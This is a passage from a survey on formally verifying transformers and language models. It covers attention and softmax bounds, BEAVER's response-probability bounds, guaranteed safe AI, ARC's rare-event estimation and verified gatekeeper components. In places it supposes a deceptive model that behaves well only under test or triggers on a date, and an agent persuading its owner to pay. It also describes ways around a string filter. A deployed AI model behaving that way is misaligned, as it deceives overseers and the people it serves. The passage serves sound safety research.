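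Shi and colleagues adapted linear bounds to transformers in 2020, and DeepT, by Bonaert and colleagues (2021), used zonotopes. For a product qk with both factors in [0, 1], two upper bounds are available, qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k. The method of Shi and colleagues always uses the first, which is poor at q = 1 and k = 0, where it gives 1 and the true product is 0. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two. The smaller of q and k equals q − ReLU(q − k), so the usual lower bound on a ReLU, with slope a, gives

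qk ≤ (1 − a)q + ak, for any a in [0, 1].

A verifier can then choose a by a fixed rule or optimize it, as DeepPoly and α-CROWN do for ordinary ReLUs.

Softmax adds a second source of error. If two scores each range over [−1, 1], each weight ranges from about 0.12 to 0.88. When both values are 1, the weighted average is always 1, but bounding the two weights separately gives an upper bound of about 1.76. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to find the exact minimum of the weighted average when the values are fixed and each score has its own interval. The minimum occurs when the scores for the smallest values are at their upper ends and all other scores are at their lower ends. After sorting the values, a verifier only has to check K + 1 split points for K tokens.

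On small models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using 16 image patches as tokens, the new method raised the share of images proved robust at radius 0.03 from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. On synthetic attention problems, the method proved 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. Looser bounds explain only part of this decline. The average margin left by the best attack also fell, from about 0.25 with 4 tokens to 0.01 with 128, so many of the larger cases may not be robust at all.

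*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) gives good reasons to attribute the difficulty of verifying transformers to the products in attention, rather than to softmax, as Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi do. If the query is fixed, an efficient algorithm finds a head's exact worst case, softmax included. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens, each varying in a box. Once the score between them can vary by a little more than 1, no efficient algorithm can always approximate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP.

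Verifiers also lose precision by bounding one operation at a time. For example, every change to a token that raises its score might also lower its value. A verifier that bounds scores and values separately combines the highest score with the highest value, even though no input produces both.

The loss can be very large in layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector by the spread of its coordinates, computed from a sum of squares. If a vector can move by at most ρ, any one coordinate can change by nearly ρ, but they cannot all do so at once. Bounding each square separately treats them as if they could. In GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, Ataei calculates that this overestimates the squared term by a factor of 767.

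### The largest transformers with sound bounds

Ataei built a tighter method that handles an attention head's scores and values together, and tested it on each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. When each token's vector could move by 0.1% of its length, every bound exceeded the true worst case by at most 10% of the output's range. When it could move by 1%, only 37% of the bounds were that tight. Replacing one word with another presumably moves its vector much further. The method's bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20, but the main computation took a median of 22 seconds with 5 tokens and 382 seconds with 13. The bounds on separate heads don't combine into a bound on GPT-2's predictions.

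The largest complete language transformer with published sound bounds seems to be TinyBERT, a compressed version of the older language model BERT. Liu and colleagues tested their method on TinyBERT and smaller sentiment classifiers, for a total of ten models and 1,400 questions. For most of the questions, they improved on the method from 2020, which was still the state of the art they compared against.

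Size alone does not rule out worst-case guarantees. *LipNeXt* (2026) obtains them for image classifiers with billions of parameters by designing the classifiers so that their outputs cannot change quickly as the input changes. Standard transformers lack this property. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that ordinary dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, and that layer normalization stops having one as the spread of its input approaches zero. For example, normalizing the vector (t, −t) gives t/√(t² + c) as the first coordinate, where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With c = 0.00001, moving t from −0.01 to 0.01 moves that coordinate from −0.95 to 0.95.

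*BlockCert* (2025) describes a theorem, checked in Lean, that adds up the errors of simplified transformer blocks, and applies it to blocks of the language model TinyLlama. The theorem needs a Lipschitz property that nobody can yet prove for real transformers, so the method assumes it. The method also measures the errors only on sample data. The result is therefore an estimate for similar data rather than a sound bound.

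### Which inputs to cover

Even a perfect verifier would need a specified set of prompts on which to check the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, and no simple formula defines the sets that matter, such as all the ways of making the same request.

One option is to list permitted substitutions. If each word in a 20-word sentence has 10 candidates (itself and nine synonyms), there are 10²⁰ possible sentences. Ataei shows that, for a single attention head, the exact worst case can be found without checking them all, by trying each candidate for the query and computing its scores with the candidates for every position, about 2,000 scores in total. This works because each key's contribution depends on only one word. After the first layer, every vector depends on several words, so the method no longer works.

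Liu and colleagues instead let the vectors of chosen words move by up to ε, and look for the largest ε at which they can prove that the predicted sentiment stays the same. The guarantee covers replacing those words with synonyms whose vectors lie within ε of the originals, but not adding or reordering words.

In the safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues list in the 2026 competition, a language model turns each whole sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to reflect its meaning, and a small classifier then labels the embedding. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in a box of embeddings.

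Such a box covers infinitely many points, but it may include points that aren't paraphrases and miss some that are. Suppose two paraphrases have the embeddings (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9). The smallest box around them also contains (0.1, 0.9), which might belong to a sentence with a different meaning or to no sentence. A third paraphrase at (1.2, 0.5) lies outside the box. Enlarging the box to include it adds more points that no text produces, and the proof may fail at one of them.

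The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that makes the embeddings, so nothing guarantees that a new paraphrase's embedding will fall inside the box. We can check by running the language model on the paraphrase, but then we could just as well run the classifier and read off the label. To know in advance that all paraphrases get the right label, we would need bounds on the language model itself.

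### Bounding the responses to one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025; the results below are from a 2026 revision) avoids these problems by fixing the prompt, which also fixes every number inside the model. Only the response remains uncertain, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and usually picks one at random. The probability μ(s) of a response s is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The paper aims to bound P, the total probability of all responses that pass an automatic test.

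The method builds a tree of partial responses. Running the model once on a partial response, called a forward pass, gives the probabilities of all its continuations. At any time the ends of the branches fall into three groups: complete responses that pass the test, complete responses that fail it, and unresolved ones. The bounds are

lower bound = total probability of the responses that passed,
upper bound = lower bound + total probability of the unresolved branches.

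The upper bound also equals 1 minus the probability of the responses that failed. Both bounds are sound at every step because every possible response is either already in the tree or continues exactly one unresolved branch. The unresolved branches are a coarse abstraction of the model's behaviour because the method assumes nothing about them except their total probability.

In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a toy model is asked to list all files and responds with a computer command. A response fails if it contains `rm`, which deletes files, or either of two other dangerous strings. The first forward pass gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12 and three other options 0.13 together. The method always expands the most likely unresolved branch, so it continues with `ls`. It stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above 0.08.

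| Forward passes so far | Response tested | Its probability | Result | Bounds on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | `ls -la` | 0.30 | pass | 0.30 to 1 |
| 3 | `ls` | 0.18 | pass | 0.48 to 1 |
| 7 | `echo ~` | 0.10 | pass | 0.58 to 1 |
| 8 | `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | fail | 0.58 to 0.91 |

The method could have immediately rejected every output that begins with `rm` or `chmod`, since no later token can undo the violation. This would have avoided three forward passes and lowered the upper bound to 0.83. BEAVER uses this shortcut for tests where it is valid.

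Expanding the most likely partial response first is the fastest way to reach a given tolerance, such as the 0.08 in the example. A continuation is never more probable than the partial response it extends, so any method has to expand every partial response with probability above the tolerance, and this one expands no others. The theorem does not establish that this rule is the fastest way to narrow the bounds or to show that a prompt is dangerous. In practice, two other rules needed 1.3 to 2.4 times as many forward passes under the same stopping condition and changed the number of prompts shown to be risky by at most two.

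Real vocabularies have more than 100,000 tokens, so BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most likely continuations at each step. It adds the probability of the discarded ones to the upper bound, so the bounds remain sound.

### Results for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if P is below 0.9, so that more than 10% of responses fail the test, and safe otherwise. If the bounds lie on both sides of 0.9, the prompt stays open. They tested five open-weight models on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task:

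- In the privacy task, a response fails if it contains an email address from a leaked collection. Responses have at most 16 tokens.
- In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ program, and a response fails if it matches a rule for insecure code. Responses have at most 32 tokens.
- In the toxicity task, a response fails if an automatic classifier called Detoxify gives any part of it, read from the start, a toxicity score of at least 0.5. Responses again have at most 32 tokens.

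Each prompt included instructions designed to provoke violations, so the results don't describe ordinary use. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts.

| Model | Toxicity (risky / safe / open) | Insecure code (risky / safe / open) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
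| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The comparison method samples complete responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones that pass or fail. This is also sound, but it wastes computation on repeated responses. BEAVER's best result was on toxicity, where it showed 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as sampling did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On insecure code it found only 1.2 times as many. On privacy the two methods gave almost the same results, although sampling needed 13 times as many forward passes.

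A prompt took about two minutes on the code and toxicity tasks and 3.5 seconds on the privacy task, with 32 prompts running at once on one GPU, or two for the largest model. The method is limited mainly by how many different responses the model might give, since extra parameters do little beyond making each forward pass slower. Suppose a model chose between two equally likely tokens at every step and always wrote more than ten tokens. With the tolerance of 0.001 used for code and toxicity, the method would stop after 1,023 forward passes with every branch unresolved, and the bounds would still be 0 and 1.

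Real models are more predictable than that, but 46% of the results on insecure code were still open. For Qwen3-4B, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of open code prompts from 176 to 99 and raised the average number of forward passes from about 220 to 6,100. Refusals can be hard to certify as safe because a model can phrase a refusal in so many ways that each one falls below the tolerance.

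### One prompt, one decoding rule, one test

A bound from BEAVER holds for one prompt, one decoding rule and one automatic test, up to a fixed response length. Changing even one word of the prompt requires a new calculation. A response that reaches the length limit counts as complete, so it can pass even if it would turn harmful after the limit, for example at token 40. "Safe" here means only that at most 10% of the responses fail the test.

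The decoding rule determines how the model picks tokens from its probabilities. The main results are for temperature 1, which uses the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour likely tokens, and greedy decoding always picks the most likely one. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, switching to greedy decoding changed the result for 163 of 300 prompts. Most of these went from open to safe, and the number of risky prompts fell from 103 to 85. A developer can verify the model under the decoding rule that users will get, but someone who downloads the weights can choose a different rule.

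The bound depends on the test as well as the model. If Detoxify misses an insult, the response counts as harmless in the bound. Whether such tests capture what people want from an aligned model is a separate question. The calculation also treats the model's computed probabilities as exact, but they vary slightly from run to run, which rounding can cause. Two runs with the same settings disagreed on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts.

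### Lower bounds on rare harms

With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER never examines a harmful response whose probability is one in a million. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for such responses. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to a prompt, average the model's internal vectors for each group, and take the difference as a direction associated with harm. Their search favours branches that are likely and aligned with this direction. The total probability of the harmful responses it finds is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm.

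As with the explanations used in compact proofs, a poor direction can waste effort but cannot make the bound unsound, because the direction only affects where the search takes place.

For one prompt to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the search generated 1,000 tokens and proved that the probability of a harmful response was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 1. If users sent that prompt ten million times, we would expect at least four harmful responses. Random sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful responses. The experiments cover only a few prompts, and most of them counted a response as harmful if it contained one of three listed terms, even if the mention was innocent.

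The method gives no upper bound on harm, so it can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented it and ran it with the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts for each of two tasks and two models. In every case it showed fewer prompts to be risky than BEAVER did, for example 20 against 47 for Gemma-3-12B on toxicity. But this comparison counted a prompt as risky only if more than 10% of responses fail, and the method was designed for much rarer failures.

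### Statistical certificates

Sampling can give an upper bound on harm if we accept a small chance that the bound is wrong. The standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives a range for an unknown probability from the number of times an event occurred in n independent trials. If none of n sampled responses is harmful, the 95% interval runs from 0 to

1 − 0.025^(1/n).

If 1,000 responses are all harmless, the upper end is about 0.37%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3.7 million responses, all harmless. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the lower end stays at zero until a harmful response turns up, which may never happen if harm is rare.

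BEAVER's bounds, by contrast, hold with certainty, because each one follows from probabilities that the method has computed and added up. The two kinds of guarantee can also be combined. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a large collection of adversarial prompts for each task and applied the Clopper–Pearson formula to the number that BEAVER's bounds showed to be risky. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy collection is risky for each of the five models. For toxicity, the lower bound is at least 83% for three of the models, but only 14% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

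The true shares could be much higher, because open prompts count as not risky. Applying the same formula to the 142 prompts shown to be safe for Qwen3-4B on toxicity implies that at least about 42% of the collection is safe in the sense defined above. Like the probabilistic certificates for quantized networks, these figures apply only to random draws from the same collection, not to prompts an attacker picks.

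Researchers can also combine the two to study models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The chain is too long for the tree to cover, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of 10 prompts per task and bounded only the answer that follows each chain. In two reasoning models, 22% and 49% of the chains containing draft code with no detected flaw led to an answer shown to be risky. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line and the answer added it, so a risky answer need not contradict the draft.

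## From provable properties to alignment properties

Robustness can be stated in a line or two of mathematics, but the guarantees people most want from advanced AI can't yet be stated that way. To prove that "this model will not deceive its users", we would need a formal definition of deception, a set of situations to cover, a model of how outputs affect people, and a proof we could feasibly find. Coarse abstraction can make proofs much easier to find and helps somewhat with specifying the situations and modeling the effects on people, but it can't provide the definition of deception.

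### What a proof about deception would need

A model can make a false statement without being deceptive, since it may be mistaken or writing fiction. It can also deceive with a true statement, as when a shop's chatbot says that no customer has complained about a product that nobody has bought yet.

We need a definition of deception even if we forbid a larger set of outputs that is easy to describe and meant to contain every deceptive one. Like a sound abstraction, this set may include too much but must not leave anything out, and we can't prove that it contains every deceptive output without defining deception. The only exceptions are extreme choices, such as forbidding all output, which are obviously safe.

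It is easier to cover too many situations on purpose than to identify exactly those that will arise. A specification can cover every token sequence that fits into the model's input, which includes every conversation the model will ever have. But the property may be false for some of these sequences. For example, a novelist may ask for a con artist's dialogue, which should contain lies, so a definition of deception would have to depend on the context.

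People can also be modelled coarsely. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person, without predicting which will occur, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This is sound if the set contains what the person actually does. But if the set allows every possible reaction, almost any sentence the model outputs could lead to harm, so only a model that outputs nothing would pass.

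Coarse abstractions have made proofs feasible for many image classifiers and controllers, but not yet for a whole large language model over a set of different prompts.

### Properties with and without a formal statement

| Property | What a formal statement needs |
|---|---|
| An output never contains a given string | The string |
| An agent never spends more than £100 a day | A list of the ways the agent can pay |
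| A car never hits a stationary obstacle | A model of the car's motion and brakes |
| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | A definition of harm, and a model of what people do with advice |
| A model never says what it believes to be false | A way to read the model's beliefs |
| A model never intends to deceive | Definitions of belief and intent that apply to a network, and a way to read both |

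Engineers can state the first three now. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Forbidding only advice that the model "believes" to be harmful would avoid this dependence, but it requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. Harm is also vague, because people disagree about borderline cases.

A developer can replace the missing definition with a second network trained to detect harm or lies. The specification is then formal, but a proof shows only that the detector never flags the model. The toxicity bounds from BEAVER have this limitation. The substitution becomes riskier as models improve, because a model more capable than the detector may produce harmful outputs that the detector accepts.

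### How small probabilities add up

If we prove that each response violates a specification with probability at most 0.001, the expected number of violations over a million responses can be as high as 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000, whether or not the violations are independent. To guarantee at most one expected violation, we would need a bound of one in a million per response. A bound of one in 100 million would keep the chance of any violation below 1%. BEAVER's "safe" label allows up to 100,000 failures in a million responses to the same prompt.

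The acceptable bound depends on how severe the harm is as well as the number of responses, because deleting a thousand databases is unacceptable even if sending a thousand rude replies may be tolerable.

Errors in the model of the world add up in a similar way. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A property proved for n steps should then hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. A better proof can't raise it, because the uncertainty is in the world model that the proof assumes.

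### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to show that their systems are safe, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. The group of 17 includes Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex. They don't think testing can provide enough assurance. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive model might also recognize tests and behave well only during them. They draw a comparison with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s, before better theory helped to bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

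"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes that a guarantee should have three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

The world model is an abstraction, so it can be sound in much the same sense as an abstraction of a network. The most ambitious version proposed for real-world phenomena is a model formally verified as a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Such a model can leave out most detail as long as it covers everything the real system could do. Less ambitious versions include causal models audited by experts and models that an AI has learned from data.

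The verifier can sometimes check each of the AI's outputs before anyone acts on it, instead of analysing the AI itself. If an AI proposes a schedule for a country's power stations, for example, a program could check that the schedule never overloads a line according to a model of the grid. The proof then doesn't depend on the size of the network that wrote the schedule. This avoids the hardest computation described so far, but the grid model must be right, and "never overloads a line" must capture what we care about.

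Dalrymple and colleagues accept some guarantees that are weaker than a proof. If no proof is available, they allow an estimate of an upper bound on the probability of harm, provided the estimate converges as the computation continues. Such an estimate can still be too low no matter when the computation stops.

### Can anyone build the world model?

Andrew Dickson (2024) disputes the world model in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, collecting accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology, saying that some proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

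Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not determine. They recommend measuring such facts and including the remaining uncertainty in the model. The guarantee then accounts for what is unknown, but it can be weak, because the verifier can't prove that a molecule is safe if the model can't rule out that it is toxic.

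They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This conclusion seems hasty, because acting successfully requires less than proving in advance that the actions will succeed. A strong chess player can win by responding to each move as it comes, without being able to prove that the position is won. They also reply, more convincingly, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit so that other people can challenge them.

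In published replies to Dickson, supporters of formal methods accepted many of the specific criticisms. They conceded that the limited use of these methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles, but they expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce and attackers to become more capable. They were right about the proofs, but making proofs easier to produce doesn't answer the objection about missing data.

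### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas in the sources considered here is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical areas. Another aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

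Ammann's revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. It has also moved £18 million from machine-learning research to tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal models and proofs. The programme's leadership explained in a November 2025 ARIA interview that it expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary machine-learning capabilities anyway.

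ARIA's programme page lists eight projects, with £22 million in funding, that test whether AI can help prove properties of widely used software and hardware. Neither of ARIA's two stated reasons for the change is an admission that the critics were right about world models. But their argument matters less under the new focus, because a program's behaviour follows from its code and the machine it runs on, and engineers can describe both far more precisely than they can describe a society or a human body.

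### Estimates in place of bounds

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour instead of bounding it, because testing can miss failures that are rare now but common later. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests may never trigger the bad behaviour, even though its cause is already in the weights.

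ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how knowing a model's mechanism could help estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶. If the model's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

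The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If one rare trigger, such as a date, makes them all true at once, the real probability can be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. This is also the tightest sound upper bound that follows from their separate probabilities alone. A verifier's bound must cover the worst case for whatever the verifier leaves out. ARC's estimators treat the parts as unrelated by default, and revise the estimate when an explanation identifies a connection. This would suit the small patternless errors that weaken compact proofs, because such errors mostly cancel.

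ARC calls its estimators mechanistic, meaning roughly that they never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a crude analysis of its structure predicts an average output of 0. We then run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the analysis implies that the other inputs behave the same way. If the network does always output 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why in order to give the correct average.

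ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. Given a short explanation of the network and the same computing time, its average squared error should be no larger than sampling's. ARC hopes it would do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit. Even if the conjecture is true, it limits only the average error over many questions, so a particular estimate could still be badly wrong.

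### Results for random networks

ARC's main method so far is cumulant propagation, which carries means, variances and more complex correlations from layer to layer, whereas a zonotope carries a set of possible values. If the input to the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, each ReLU's output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Adding the means gives the correct mean of 0.80. Adding the variances gives 0.68, which is too high because the two neurons are never on together and so are negatively correlated. Adding their covariance of −0.16 twice gives the true variance of 0.36.

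In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), ARC applied this method to fully connected networks with random weights. If the network is wide enough, the method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same accuracy, where n is the network's width. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. It could also estimate some probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect, with an error below 30%. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) adds that the method's programs often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimized them for the hardware.

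The method does not yet work on trained networks. Training can make a few complex correlations important, and the method drops most complex correlations to save time. ARC hopes to record the relevant ones as they form during training. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC gives another reason to watch training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless.

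Even tiny trained networks are difficult to explain. In *AlgZoo* (2026), Hilton reports on a set of small test models. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and substantial work on one with 432 parameters has not produced a full explanation.

### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for estimating how often a given token is a model's top choice on a chosen distribution of inputs. The models were trained transformers with one to four layers. One kind of method searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for oversampling them. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates to the rare case. Both were more accurate than plain sampling, and search was more accurate than extrapolation.

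*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines how these methods fail at probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The search often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens and then returns an estimate of zero, which is the most dangerous mistake if the token stands for a catastrophe. The extrapolation splits each internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different states, wrongly treating them as independent. Its estimates for rare tokens tend to be too high.

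Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones, such as six successive steps with a probability of one in ten each for an event with probability 10⁻⁶. It often had lower errors than the extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the extrapolation could do better because its estimates were too high. But a method that usually overestimates still doesn't give a sound upper bound. Parulekar and Liu's method also relies on a fitted distribution of internal states, and errors in that distribution carry over to the result.

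In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding explanations for neural networks is feasible.

The specification problem also remains, because ARC's estimators need a way to decide which outputs are catastrophic. Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to. The goal has to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better.

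### What machine-written proofs change

AI has recently removed much of the labour of writing formal proofs. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean in 24 days. The work found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed a different argument or a correction. In November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* followed with a formalization of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

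Agents that can write formal proofs should make verification tools much more trustworthy. Proving a verifier's code correct used to take so much expert work that most developers didn't attempt it. Agents that can formalize 15,000 pages of group theory should be able to verify the roughly 2,000 lines of Python in Murray's certifier. They could also prove abstract transformers sound for functions that automatic solvers cannot handle, such as GELU.

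It changes less for the properties in the lower half of the table above. The classification theorem had a precise statement that mathematicians agreed on and a human proof to follow, but "This model will not deceive its users" has neither. If agents prove a formal version of it, Lean will check the proof against the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement matches what they meant. As Ammann puts it, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

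A proof may also be too long to write, or may not exist. Proofs of 43 million lines are now possible, and AI may get better at finding shorter ones, but unless NP and coNP are equal, some true specifications have no short proof. Other specifications have no proof because they are false. For example, if some unusual prompt makes a model lie, the claim that it never lies is false, and a stronger prover can only find the counterexample sooner.

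Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) conjectured in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that mechanistic estimators can always do slightly better than sampling, in a precise sense. If the conjecture had been true, AI systems could have searched for estimators with this formal property without anyone having to define "mechanistic". An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in December 2026 or shortly before, and ARC verified it in Lean. This result, ARC's latest, shows the power of AI provers but leaves people with the task of defining "mechanistic".

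ARC sees this as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, but it removes a promising way to formalize it. ARC had spent about a person-year on the conjecture, and now thinks it was a mistake to put so much effort into a formal problem that AI was likely to solve soon. It has shifted effort towards conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

### Verifying a small component

A less ambitious plan is to leave the model unverified and prove something about a small program that controls what the model can do. The proof can then use the coarsest possible abstraction of the model, which is that it may output anything. This abstraction is sound for every model, however large or deceptive.

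Suppose an agent can make payments only through a limiter that rejects any payment that would take the day's total above £100. A proof about the limiter's few lines of code guarantees that no agent can exceed the limit. The specification still needs care, because a limit of £100 on each payment but not on the total would let the agent make a thousand payments.

Ammann describes a similar arrangement for physical systems, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. Suppose a neural network drives a car towards a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, and the backup controller brakes fully. Full braking slows the car by 5 m/s each second, and the engine can speed it up by at most 3 m/s each second. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car could travel about 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s before the next check. Stopping from that speed takes another 41.2 metres. The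 car therefore avoids the obstacle if the monitor switches to the backup whenever the gap is less than 43.3 metres at this speed.

The argument's only assumption about the network is that it cannot exceed the engine's power, but the argument also depends on the brakes working as described. On ice, they might slow the car by only 2 m/s each second, and stopping from 20.3 m/s would then take 103 metres. Proving a property of one component also reveals little about how the parts behave together, as the collisions found in the full ACAS Xu system showed.

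Filters for text are as easy to verify but much less useful, because the meaning of a text depends on more than its characters. A filter can provably block every command that contains `rm`, the Unix command for deleting files, but it will also block the harmless word "format" and allow `find . -delete`, which deletes files too. Even this simple property is easy to get wrong. A filter that removes the string instead of blocking the command can turn `rrmm` into `rm`. Trying to prove the property would expose this mistake, but not that the specification omits other ways to delete files.

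A neural filter might recognize more dangerous commands, but it would again put the definition of a dangerous command inside a network. Combining two filters that each miss one attack in 1,000 reduces the miss rate to one in a million only if their mistakes are independent, but an attacker will look for inputs that fool both.

Verified components have worked in practice. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core with a formal proof of correctness, which withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such a core can stop an AI agent's program from accessing files and devices without permission. The guarantee covers the whole system only if every route to those files and devices passes through the verified part and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

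Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software but does not consider it a substitute for AI safety work. The payment limiter, for example, stops the agent from spending more than £100, but not from persuading the account's owner to send the money. To rule that out, the specification would have to cover what the agent says to people and how they respond.
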